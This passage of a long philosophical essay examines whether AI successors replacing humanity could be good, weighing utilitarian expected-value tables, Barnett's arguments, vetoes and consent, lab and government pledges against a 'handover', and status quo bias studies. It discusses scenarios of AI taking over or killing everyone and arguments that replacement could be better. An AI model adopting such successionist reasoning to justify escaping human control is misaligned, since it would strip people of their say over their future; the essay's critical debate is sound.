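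Easily copied minds could also have bad lives. Shulman and Bostrom note that competition among them could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and that owners might delete a mind as soon as a newer version came out. The result would be an enormous number of short lives, which is not the future Shiller has in mind.

Whether a successor is better also depends on what makes a life good. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, minds built to want only that at least fourteen stars exist would be perfectly well off. Hardly anyone would give up human civilisation for a galaxy full of them. Even when everyone agrees that the individual lives are good, there is no agreed way to add them up. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares the view that we should maximise total well-being with the view that an extra life improves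 the world only if its well-being is above some critical level. If the most efficient way to raise the total is to create vast numbers of barely happy minds, the best world on the first view could be bad on the second.

### Barnett's position and its critics

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defends the more limited claim that human extinction would not be astronomically bad if a flourishing AI civilisation followed. He still thinks extinction would be a devastating tragedy, because billions of people would die, and he does not want AI to replace anyone by force.

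The two claims are compatible because they concern different losses. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct, which may involve suffering and early deaths, from the state of being extinct, in which humanity no longer does any of the things it might have gone on to do. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, and that extinction seems to differ in that no one survives them. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would kill billions and leave no civilisation behind. If AI killed everyone and then built a good civilisation, the deaths would be just as terrible, but on Barnett's view much of the future's value would remain.

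Barnett therefore rejects a common argument for delaying AI. In his "astronomical waste" argument, Bostrom claims that the future could contain so many good lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it would be worth a long delay. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies to asteroids but not straightforwardly to AI, because an AI takeover would not necessarily leave the future empty. He compares replacement by AI to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. One critic answered that our children share much of our culture and many of our values, whereas AIs might share very little. Barnett expects AIs to inherit more than that, because developers train them on human data.

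Another critic compared the idea that extinction might be fine if it led to higher utility to a Nazi-style view that genocide is acceptable if the replacements are superior. The critic thought classical utilitarianism might well imply this, and took that as a reason to reject the theory. Barnett answered that he doesn't think extinction is anything close to fine. That seems a fair reply to the charge of approving genocide, since he does not say that the successors' happiness would make up for the deaths.

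The critic also objected, with more force, that Barnett seemed to treat the moral worth of AIs as a reason to press on despite a risk that everyone dies. Once the loss of the future counts for little, a government can accept a higher risk of mass killing in exchange for other benefits. Barnett illustrated the trade-off by supposing that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. If advanced AI could prevent all of the 68 million deaths that would otherwise occur each year, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population. On these figures, a pause would save lives overall only if it lowered the risk by more than 8.3 percentage points. The calculation favors AI by assuming that it would prevent every death from the first day of the pause.

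A third critic granted that an AI-run future might matter as much as a human one but still favoured a pause. The critic argued that a pause would give people time to learn how to give AIs cooperative instincts and a character suited to forming peaceful coalitions, and would let them avoid creating AIs in the middle of a race between rival systems. Barnett doubted that people would use the time well. He feared they would entrench existing biases, and that enforcing a pause would take a lot of surveillance and coercion. He conceded that a short pause of known length might help if it had no other drawbacks.

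### Which successor arrives

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists conditions under which he would be more willing to accept artificial successors. The first is that they are conscious. He hopes that consciousness comes with any sufficiently intelligent information processing, but fears that it might come with only a few kinds of processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them.

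Alexander would also like the successors to be separate individuals. Developers can already run millions of copies of one model, but the copies might work together more like a hive mind than a nation, which would make it unclear how many lives to count. Finally, he hopes that the successors would care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any AI would study physics because physics is useful, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and intense optimisation for a single goal could remove it.

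He thinks merging with AI would not avoid the problem. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects enhanced humans to fall behind AIs in the same way. He also doubts that a successor he would accept will appear by default.

Consciousness makes the largest difference to how valuable a successor would be. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and would turn to AI successors only if humanity faced severe threats. A commentary on their paper, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker who wrote novels or played the piano superbly without being aware of it. Probably few would, and a whole world of such activity seems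 no better. But Mogensen argues, in an interview presented by Qureshi and Wiblin, that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. Barnett thinks that an AI's preferences could matter even if it worked very differently from a human brain.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let a future in which humans carry on have a value of 1. Suppose that a civilisation of successors would be worth N if they have experiences and nothing if they do not, and let p be the probability that they do:

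expected value of replacement = p × N + (1 − p) × 0 = pN

Replacement has the higher expected value whenever pN is greater than 1.

| Probability that successors have experiences | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2 | 200 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 500 |

If a conscious successor civilisation would be ten times as good as ours, replacing us has the higher expected value once the probability that the successors are conscious passes 10%. If it would be a thousand times as good, the threshold is 0.1%. A gamble with a 99.8% chance of leaving the universe without any experience would then count as an improvement, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the method. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

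Successors with experiences could also be miserable. Suppose their civilisation would be worth 10 if their lives were good and −10 if their lives were bad. Let q be the probability that their lives are good, given that they have experiences. The expected value is then 10p(2q − 1). With p at 50%, this exceeds 1 only if q is above 60%.

The calculation so far assumes that we must choose now. Suppose we could wait until we knew whether the successors would have experiences, and replace humanity only if they would. Ignoring the cost of delay, with p at 20% and N at 10, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 2 for replacing humanity immediately. With N at 1,000, the figures would be 200.8 and 200, so keeping humanity as a fallback would add only 0.4%. But if people used the delay to build better minds and raised p from 20% to 40%, the expected value of replacement would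 double, however large N was. Someone who cares only about the total therefore has a strong reason to shape the successors before creating them, and the astronomical waste argument for delay applies again.

Barnett accepts that doubts about AI consciousness could support a utilitarian case for delay, but complains that advocates of a pause rarely make that case. His own argument about 680 million deaths is hard to base on total well-being alone, because even that many deaths would be a small loss compared with a future of millions of years. He can give those deaths more weight because he says he is partial to people already alive and impartial only about those who are not. This position is coherent, but if people alive today get special weight, their wish not to be replaced may deserve some too.

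### Value to someone

Another objection is that value is always value to someone. Replacement would not be better for the people alive now, and if the digital minds never came into existence, there would be no one to lose anything. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people".

The obvious reply to the charge that this value would belong to no one is that it would belong to the successors. Their happiness would matter to them, as that of Williams's aliens would to the aliens, so nobody has to believe in value that exists apart from any person. I think this answers the charge, but it does not show that we have a reason to create the successors, because declining to create them would still deprive nobody.

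Shulman and Bostrom point out, though, that in its strict form the objection gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Like Fehige's view of new preferences, it also gives us no reason to bring about happy human lives. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, so if people freely chose to have no more children and nobody suffered, the end of humanity would not be bad, with or without successors. Someone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake therefore needs a different objection.

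A less extreme position gives extra weight to people who already exist without ignoring everyone else. Replacement could then be better overall, but the gain would have to be larger than if everyone counted equally.

Someone could also deny that the value of a future depends only on the lives in it. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that specifying what determines value opens humans to replacement, presumably by something that has more of it. This follows if value depends only on happiness or intelligence, but not if it depends partly on a relation, such as being our descendants or continuing our traditions, because being happier or cleverer does not give a stranger more of that relation. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, connects what humanity is with what makes it valuable. Some philosophers define "human" to include artificial descendants of comparable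 moral status, so two people who both want to prevent human extinction may disagree completely about replacement.

### What the opposition would be evidence of

On this view, we can learn a good deal from public opposition about harm to people who already exist. Those who dread being replaced would probably suffer if they lived through it, and they can report that dread better than anyone else. This could matter even for Shiller, whose principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little. He says that extinction would have to be possible in relative comfort, and that condition would not be met if most people spent their last decades in despair.

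How much this protects people depends on what "comparatively" means. Suppose that 8 billion people each lost the equivalent of ten good years by being replaced, a total of 80 billion years. If this gave 100 billion digital minds ten good years each, they would gain 1,000 billion years. A large enough gain can make almost any loss comparatively small. Shiller's remark about relative comfort suggests that he wants a firmer limit, but adding up well-being does not provide one.

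Barnett suspects that people care less about the species than their opposition suggests. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the second, everyone gets two hellish years, then dies painfully and is replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but that future also gives them 98 more years and a far better life, so their choice would reveal little about how much they value humanity's survival. A fairer test would offer a hundred good years either way and vary only who came afterwards.

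The same opposition is much weaker evidence about the worth of the successors' lives. Specialists dispute whether a digital mind would feel anything, and the public has no special way of knowing. If people reject replacement because of what it would do to them, they will reject it about as often whether the successors would be joyful or feel nothing, so the likelihood ratio for that question is close to 1. Some survey answers are more informative, such as those of the British respondents who expected people to treat human-like AI poorly. But those answers concern digital minds living among humans, and are weak evidence about a civilisation that digital minds would run for themselves.

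Bentham's Bulldog argues that if what we want conflicts with what is objectively valuable, we should choose the latter. If nothing is objectively valuable, he expects wise AIs to work from an improved version of human values, so human preferences would matter again as the starting point. He doesn't think humans need to make most of the important decisions in either case. Shiller is more cautious and would not impose replacement on anyone, although simply adding up well-being would favour imposing it if the successors were numerous and happy enough.

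## The view that people have the right to decide, right or wrong

A right to refuse would give Shiller a firmer reason not to force replacement on anyone, however happy the successors would be. The same right stops the surgeon from operating on the patient who mistakenly turns down ten more healthy years. On this view, nobody may replace people who object, even if the replacement would be an improvement. Public opposition could therefore settle what anyone is allowed to do, even if we can learn nothing from it about the value of an artificial civilisation.

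### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill every human and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Still, a trick with microbes or a computer virus might defeat them, and Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want us to try it.

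Alexander asks whether that would be speciesist. He says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. In his view, basic rights to life, liberty and property override any question about which side is more advanced.

Reversing the roles makes it clearer that this is not a ranking of species. Suppose a human fleet sets out to exterminate a peaceful, less advanced alien people. Loyalty to humanity would be some reason to hope the fleet wins, but the aliens' right to life would be a reason to stop it. Most people who would resist an alien fleet would presumably condemn the human one too, so their resistance probably rests on more than loyalty. These rights, unlike the loyalty that Bernard Williams defended, would also let an impartial third party decide who should win.

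Alexander adds that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. That may be true, but his argument would be weaker against Williams's benevolent aliens, and the right to life doesn't depend on how good the aliens are.

The case has little bearing on peaceful replacement. Alexander himself would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if the AI did not want to do it by force.

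### Three vetoes

People who say that humanity should decide its own future could be claiming any of three vetoes. A personal veto covers what others do to one's own body, life and property. A majority veto covers what other people do to themselves. A generational veto covers who will exist after the present generation.

| Case | Personal veto blocks it? | Majority veto blocks it? | Generational veto blocks it? |
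|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and builds a happy civilisation | Yes | No | Yes |
| A government orders everyone to have a brain implant | Yes | No | No |
| A woman buys an implant that most people dislike | No | Yes | No |
| A company creates a billion happy digital minds and harms nobody | No | No | Yes |

The personal veto is the easiest to defend, partly because the person who uses it usually bears the consequences of her own mistakes. The patient who refuses the operation loses ten years of her own life. Everyone can also hold this veto at once, since one patient's refusal does not stop another from having the operation. Governments do override it when they quarantine infectious people or force owners to sell land for dams. But hardly anyone thinks a government may kill people because others would benefit.

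However, the personal veto would not prevent human extinction. If people freely had so few children that each generation was half the size of the last, 8 billion people would dwindle to about one after 33 generations, and nobody would have violated anyone's rights. The veto would not keep the world familiar either. A man who refuses to own a car cannot forbid his neighbours to drive, even if his town becomes hard to live in without one.

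The majority veto matters most for enhancement. Suppose 70% of a country's voters want to ban a memory implant, and a woman of fifty wants to buy one because she is struggling at work. If the government ordered those voters to have the implant, they would object that their bodies are their own. The same principle applies to her body, so they cannot rely on it and also overrule her because they dislike the implant.

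The majority has a better case if one person's choice to get an implant affects other people's choices. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for every job at a law firm, so each has a 10% chance. The first to get an implant will get the job. Once all ten have implants, each is back to a 10% chance, and all of them have paid for brain surgery. Every candidate might reasonably vote for a ban, even though each would want the implant if the others could have it. Many Americans expect brain chips to create this kind of pressure, and the pressure is a fair reason for a majority to step in.

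But the argument applies only to benefits that come from being ahead of other people. It gives no reason to ban an implant that prevents dementia, because a woman who keeps her memory does not put her neighbour at a disadvantage. Even in the lawyers' case, a rule against hiring on the basis of implants might remove much of the pressure without a ban.

Building a digital mind differs from enhancing oneself because it creates someone else. A company that created a billion digital minds would change the society everyone lives in, and a majority can regulate that without claiming authority over anyone's body. Existing people's right to decide therefore supports a ban on creating artificial successors much better than a ban on adults enhancing themselves, although the American public favours the two bans about equally.

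The generational veto is the hardest to defend. A couple who decline to have children decide only about their own lives, but if the people of 2030 forbid digital minds for all time, they also bind the people of 2130, who may want them. It is hard to see why the people of 2030 should have more authority over the society of 2130 than the people living in it.

That objection applies equally to a permanent handover. If the people of 2030 gave control to an AI that nobody could later remove, they would bind the people of 2130 too. A more defensible claim is that each generation is something like a trustee, who may run an estate for a time but may not give it away. On this view, a generation could refuse to create artificial successors for now, but it could not ban them forever or give them permanent control.

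Someone could therefore consistently accept the personal veto and reject the other two. She would be entitled to resist the alien fleet, but would have no right to stop her neighbour from getting an implant or her descendants from building digital minds.

### Control that people hold together

If an AI took charge of civilisation but left everyone alive and comfortable, people would still lose their share in deciding how their society is run. Each person has a claim to that share, but nobody can exercise it alone. If eight cousins own a farm together, none of them may sell it without the others' agreement, but if each could block every repair, the buildings would decay.

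Requiring unanimity about humanity's future would rule out every option, including staying as we are, because someone would object to each. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a proposal, about 8,000 would object. Shared control therefore needs a procedure whose decisions bind even those who disagree. But no procedure could authorise killing them, because their lives were never under shared control.

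### People who have no vote

In 1959, about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections. A referendum on digital minds would also have people with votes deciding about those without. Majorities have often been wrong about outsiders, and anyone who defends a right to decide needs to explain why it doesn't cover the Swiss vote.

The best explanation is that Swiss women already existed, lived under Swiss law and could say what they wanted, whereas minds that nobody has built cannot complain that they were left out. Once digital minds existed and could suffer or protest, though, a human majority would have no more right to ignore them than Swiss men had to ignore women. Hughes's proposal that machines gain legal status as they earn trust would at least give them a way to be included, although humans would judge whether they were trustworthy.

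Future humans have a stronger claim to be heard now, since many will exist unless humanity dies out, and they will live with what we decide. Governments can appoint someone to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner for the people of 2130 could say with some confidence that they will want good health and a say in their own affairs. It would be harder for her to say what they would want on AI succession, because they might also want cures that only superintelligent AI could discover.

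Representing possible digital minds would be stranger. Designers could build minds that love being alive or minds that care only about counting stars, so a representative could not know what the minds would want until someone had decided what to build. She could insist that nobody build minds that would suffer, but she could not say that possible minds want to exist, because minds that are never built want nothing. It seems about right to let her speak, and perhaps delay a decision, but not to give her a vote for every mind a proposal would create, since numbers alone would then decide the outcome.

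Refusing a technology is also a choice made for other people. If the present generation declines to build an AI that could cure cancer, people who fall ill in 2060 will bear the consequences. Every option imposes something on people who were not consulted, so a defender of the right to decide needs a reason to treat refusal differently from acceptance.

### Why a refusal can come first

The usual reason is that people can reverse a refusal. Swiss men voted again in 1971, and about two-thirds supported women's suffrage. The twelve-year delay harmed women, some of whom died before they could vote in a national election. But a country that wrongly refuses to hand control to an AI can also correct its mistake with another vote, whereas a country that wrongly accepts may never get another vote unless the AI allows one.

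This asymmetry has an awkward consequence. Suppose every generation votes on a permanent handover, and each has only a 10% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one of the first ten generations approves is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Humanity would then probably give up control, even though each generation was very likely to refuse. Requiring two generations in a row to approve would cut the chance to about 8%. Both figures assume independent votes, but a generation that approved would probably raise children who were more likely to approve, so the rule would work less well than this suggests. Being able to reverse a refusal therefore helps only if approving an irreversible step is considerably harder than refusing it.

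Some refusals are also harder to reverse than the argument assumes. While one country waits, another may build the system, and the police powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban might outlast the reasons for it. A handover might also happen without any single irreversible step, so voters would have no obvious moment at which to refuse. If officials leave a few more decisions to AI each year, they could reverse any one of those changes, but after thirty years nobody may know how to run a tax office without AI.

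### Public claims to a right to decide

Campaigners, a government and the heads of AI companies have all made versions of this claim since October 2025. That month the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

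Because the Statement has both conditions, scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe would not be enough to lift the prohibition without public acceptance. The context published with the Statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists extinction as well as losses of freedom, dignity and control, which people could suffer even if superintelligence never killed anyone.

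Supporters differ in which condition they stress. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants the public to have a much stronger say. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". But Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, called the Statement simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Some signatories may care mainly about safety and have little objection to a safe superintelligence that the public did not want.

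Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, applies the demand for consent to futures in which nobody is massacred. In one such future, which people in San Francisco call a "handover", humanity gives a godlike AI control of its future and lives on in comfort. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also quotes a later essay by Alexander, who would rather let an AI choose humanity's direction once we have determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. That is consistent with his opposition to the alien fleet, since nobody uses force. But if "our" means a few hundred people at one company, their satisfaction does not mean that everyone else has consented.

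An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that a handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a lecture that people in the AI industry largely accept that machines will take charge because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Resignation of this kind is not consent, just as a patient's signature on a form is not consent if the surgeon has told her he will operate regardless.

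Some of the people building AI systems now say publicly that humans should stay in charge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied in November 2026 that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should not give up self-determination or legitimacy to become more efficient or secure, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). His position is close to the pure form of the view, since it would protect self-government even where self-government worked less well.

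Five days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding.

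On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that elected governments must shape AI's future. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. It would require that people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks, and that independent experts can check developers' work. It would also aim to give the public confidence that AI is a force for good, but that is different from asking the public whether to build superintelligence.

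The "always" in Burnham's principle goes further than a right to decide. People with that right could presumably decide to hand over control, but the principle would forbid it. Burnham could defend the principle by pointing out that later generations would lose their own right to decide. Courts refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, even though he gives up only his own freedom.

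It is less clear how much these commitments will constrain anyone. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit on superintelligence should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to labs that broke it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have no better plan, only talk of "doing something democratic". He knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

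The companies have at least shown that they can wait. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic gave security and alignment as its main reasons for the six-week delay. The 14-day wait would be too short to organise a referendum.

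### What would count as consent

Neither the Statement's signatories nor the companies have defined what would count as public consent. Where the personal veto applies, each person has to agree for herself, so a 99% vote for compulsory uploading would not authorise anyone to upload the remaining 1%. Consent is harder to define for matters under shared control, though polls, votes, citizens' assemblies and treaties could each supply part of it.

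A poll can show that buy-in is missing, but it is a poor way to establish that buy-in exists, because people can't give permission without knowing that they are giving it. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence sounds fine has not authorised a company to build it, just as a man who tells a neighbour that surgery sounds sensible has not agreed to an operation.

A vote is a deliberate act with known consequences, so it comes closer to consent. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even a landslide in the United States could not authorise a change to everyone's future. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, and giving up human control would be a bigger change than any constitutional amendment.

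Citizens' assemblies address a different problem, that most voters have little time to study the question. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent months hearing evidence on abortion before recommending a change in the law, and the whole electorate voted on the change in 2018. An assembly on AI successors could work the same way. It would be a mistake to let the assembly make the final decision, because other voters have not agreed to be bound by it, even if its members come to know much more than they do.

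Treaties can bind several countries at once, which a national vote cannot. But governments sign treaties, and some governments do not answer to voters. Britain wants to agree the Manchester Compact through the G20, where most countries have no seat of their own. This sort of agreement could reasonably be enough for a treaty to delay handing control to AI, because its members could withdraw or amend it later. But a treaty to hand over control would need approval from voters in most of the world, probably more than once and some years apart.

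These procedures would produce consent only if a refusal could stop the project. At present, no vote or assembly has that power over the companies trying to build superintelligence. A no vote in one country might only move the work to another, and voters who expected that might vote yes to keep the work at home.

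## Whether opposition is a bias toward the status quo

People may be entitled to refuse a future just because it is unfamiliar, but a refusal on those grounds is no evidence that the future would be bad. Someone with a pure status quo bias favours the present state only because it is the present state. She would turn down good futures as often as bad ones, so the likelihood ratio of her answer would be 1. In a poll, her answer looks the same as that of someone who has thought about the alternatives and prefers the present on its merits.

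### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to tell whether opposition to a change reflects status quo bias. Suppose a woman thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe and affordable method. She would almost certainly not want to lower it either, so she must think that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Human intelligence could have settled at many different levels, and very few of them can be better than the levels just above and below, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of those few. She may have a good reason to think that it is, but if she cannot give one, we should suspect status quo bias.

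The test raises a problem for some familiar objections to enhancement. One objection is that nobody would benefit if all children were cleverer, because nobody would get ahead. But if intelligence were useful only for getting ahead, making everyone less intelligent by the same amount would do no harm. Hardly anyone believes that, since less intelligent doctors would miss more tumours.

The test applies to lifespan too. In 2013 most Americans told Pew they would not want treatments that let people live to 120, but presumably few would want to die at 60. Bostrom and Ord found the same pattern in a 2004 report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried about much longer lives, denied wanting shorter ones, and did not explain why both would be worse.

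Some opponents of enhancement pass the reversal test easily. Michael Sandel objects to parents designing their children, but he seems to think parents already control their children too much, so he isn't defending the present level of control. The test doesn't always favour change. If everyone became four inches taller, we would need new clothes and vehicles and gain nothing obvious in return.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four reasons that could justify keeping a trait as it is:

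- Evolution may have set the trait at its best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is less plausible for intelligence, because large brains once used scarce food and made childbirth more dangerous, and these costs have shrunk. Evolution also did not select for happiness, as Shiller noted.
- Changing may cost too much. The United States could reasonably keep its own units even if metric ones are better. Cleverer children would need a new school curriculum, but schools would pay that cost once, and the benefits would last.
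- The change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that surprises can also be good. A tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or humour.
- We may have no duty to create better-off people in place of others. But this is no objection to enhancing people who already exist, unless the change is so large that it turns them into someone else.

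Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought.

Many of Pew's respondents could pass the test. Someone who expects everyone to feel pressure to get a brain chip is identifying a drawback of the change, and can do so without believing that people already process information at the ideal speed. The argument from risk is much stronger against AI successors than against brain chips, because the possible losses include human extinction.

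### Undoing the therapy

Bostrom and Ord's second test addresses several of these answers at once. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and nearly everyone would want to use it. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the accident. The question is whether they should add poison to the water to stay as they are.

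If average intelligence is 100, the poison would lower it to 90, and the therapy would keep it at 100. Once the poison was gone, average intelligence would rise to 110. Someone who would let it rise has accepted the result the therapy would have produced without the poison. So she needs a special reason to oppose using the therapy to raise average intelligence directly from 100 to 110.

This double reversal test separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of a trait and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. At first, people have to act to keep their intelligence where it is, but later they would have to act to stop it from rising. Anyone who refuses to add poison has already weighed the risks and transition costs of being more intelligent and decided that they are worth bearing.

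She might also refuse because poisoning people is wrong whatever its results. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two cases may differ morally in this way, and they limit their conclusion to whether the consequences would be good.

### Experiments with a marked option

The main evidence that people have a status quo bias comes from experiments that vary which option is the existing one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people imaginary decisions, such as how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. Some people chose among four options with none marked as the current policy, while others saw the same four and learned that one of them was.

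*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) reports that 17 of the 24 options in the four-option questions were most popular when presented as the status quo, less popular with no label, and least popular when presented as a departure from the status quo. For 14 options, the difference in popularity between the status quo and departure versions was statistically significant.

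Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the decisions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias in decisions about safety budgets, investments and college jobs, but little sign of it in a decision about the colour of a new car. Changing the colour would cost nothing, and the buyer would know exactly what she was getting. In the other decisions, people might have imagined drawbacks or risks that the question did not mention. A professor offered a job elsewhere, for example, might think about moving house and losing friends. Some of the apparent bias in these experiments may therefore be ordinary caution.

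Real choices also show large effects. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service.

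The psychologist Scott Eidelman and colleagues found that people tend to assume that what exists is good, and that what has existed for longer is better. In one of their experiments, people rated acupuncture more highly when they were told it was older. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, which reports four studies of 2,454 adults, found that people also judged an unfamiliar technology more favourably if they thought it had been invented before they were born.

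Despite that finding, young adults are more worried about AI than older ones in several American polls, so age and familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The size of the bias is also uncertain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if voters would otherwise be evenly split between two candidates, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. A bias of that size could turn an evenly divided public into a majority against a new technology, but not one as large as the majority for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. The bias may be stronger, though, when the change is larger.

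### The experience machine in reverse

The experiments closest to a question about humanity's future concern a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and he concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

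De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were just refusing to leave the lives they had. He reversed the case by telling students to imagine they were already in an experience machine and asking whether they would like to leave. Each version had 24 students. When life outside was not described, 54% chose reality, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. Only 13% chose it if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

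For comparison, Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave a version of Nozick's original case to 79 students, and 84% chose reality. We can make a rough estimate from the two results. Assume that nobody likes change for its own sake, so that each person either always chooses reality, always chooses the machine, or always stays put:

always choose reality = 54%

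always choose the machine = 100% − 84% = 16%

always stay put = 84% − 54% = 30%

On this estimate, most people who refuse to plug in really do prefer reality. But the estimate is shaky because the two groups of students were different, the two machines were described differently, and with only 24 students, the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Another problem with De Brigard's reversal is that it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers removed the status quo by asking about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. About 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. That is about 40 percentage points more than the share who would plug into Nozick's machine, but Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributed only 12 of those points to removing the status quo. He attributed the rest to asking about a stranger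 and to removing other distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work.

Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable, so people who value reality might still have thought the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people the same question, and 73 chose reality. A survey that removed the status quo but also made one option far more pleasant could therefore hide a strong preference for the other.

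Even people who choose to stay in De Brigard's machine may not be biased. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that leaving it would mean losing everyone they know. Weijers tested how much relationships matter by offering people a place in a machine, and 42% thought they should accept. The figure was 68% when he added that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and could no longer meet them in reality. Many people apparently wanted to stay in reality because of the people in it, which is a good reason to stay.

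### Keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. If Michelangelo could turn his David into a slightly better statue, we would still have a reason to keep the David.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain that Cohen had two reasons for keeping existing things. A thing can deserve to be kept as the particular valuable thing it is, like the David. It can also matter to someone because of her relation to it, as a wedding dress matters to the woman who wore it. Cohen thought both reasons applied to human beings, because they are valuable creatures and "they are us". He even doubted that he would want to rid humanity of all its faults, such as envy.

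Cohen's view avoids a difficulty in the claim that human nature is special, because it doesn't require our nature to be the best possible. If evolution had made us very different, he could say that we should keep that nature, since it would be the one that existed.

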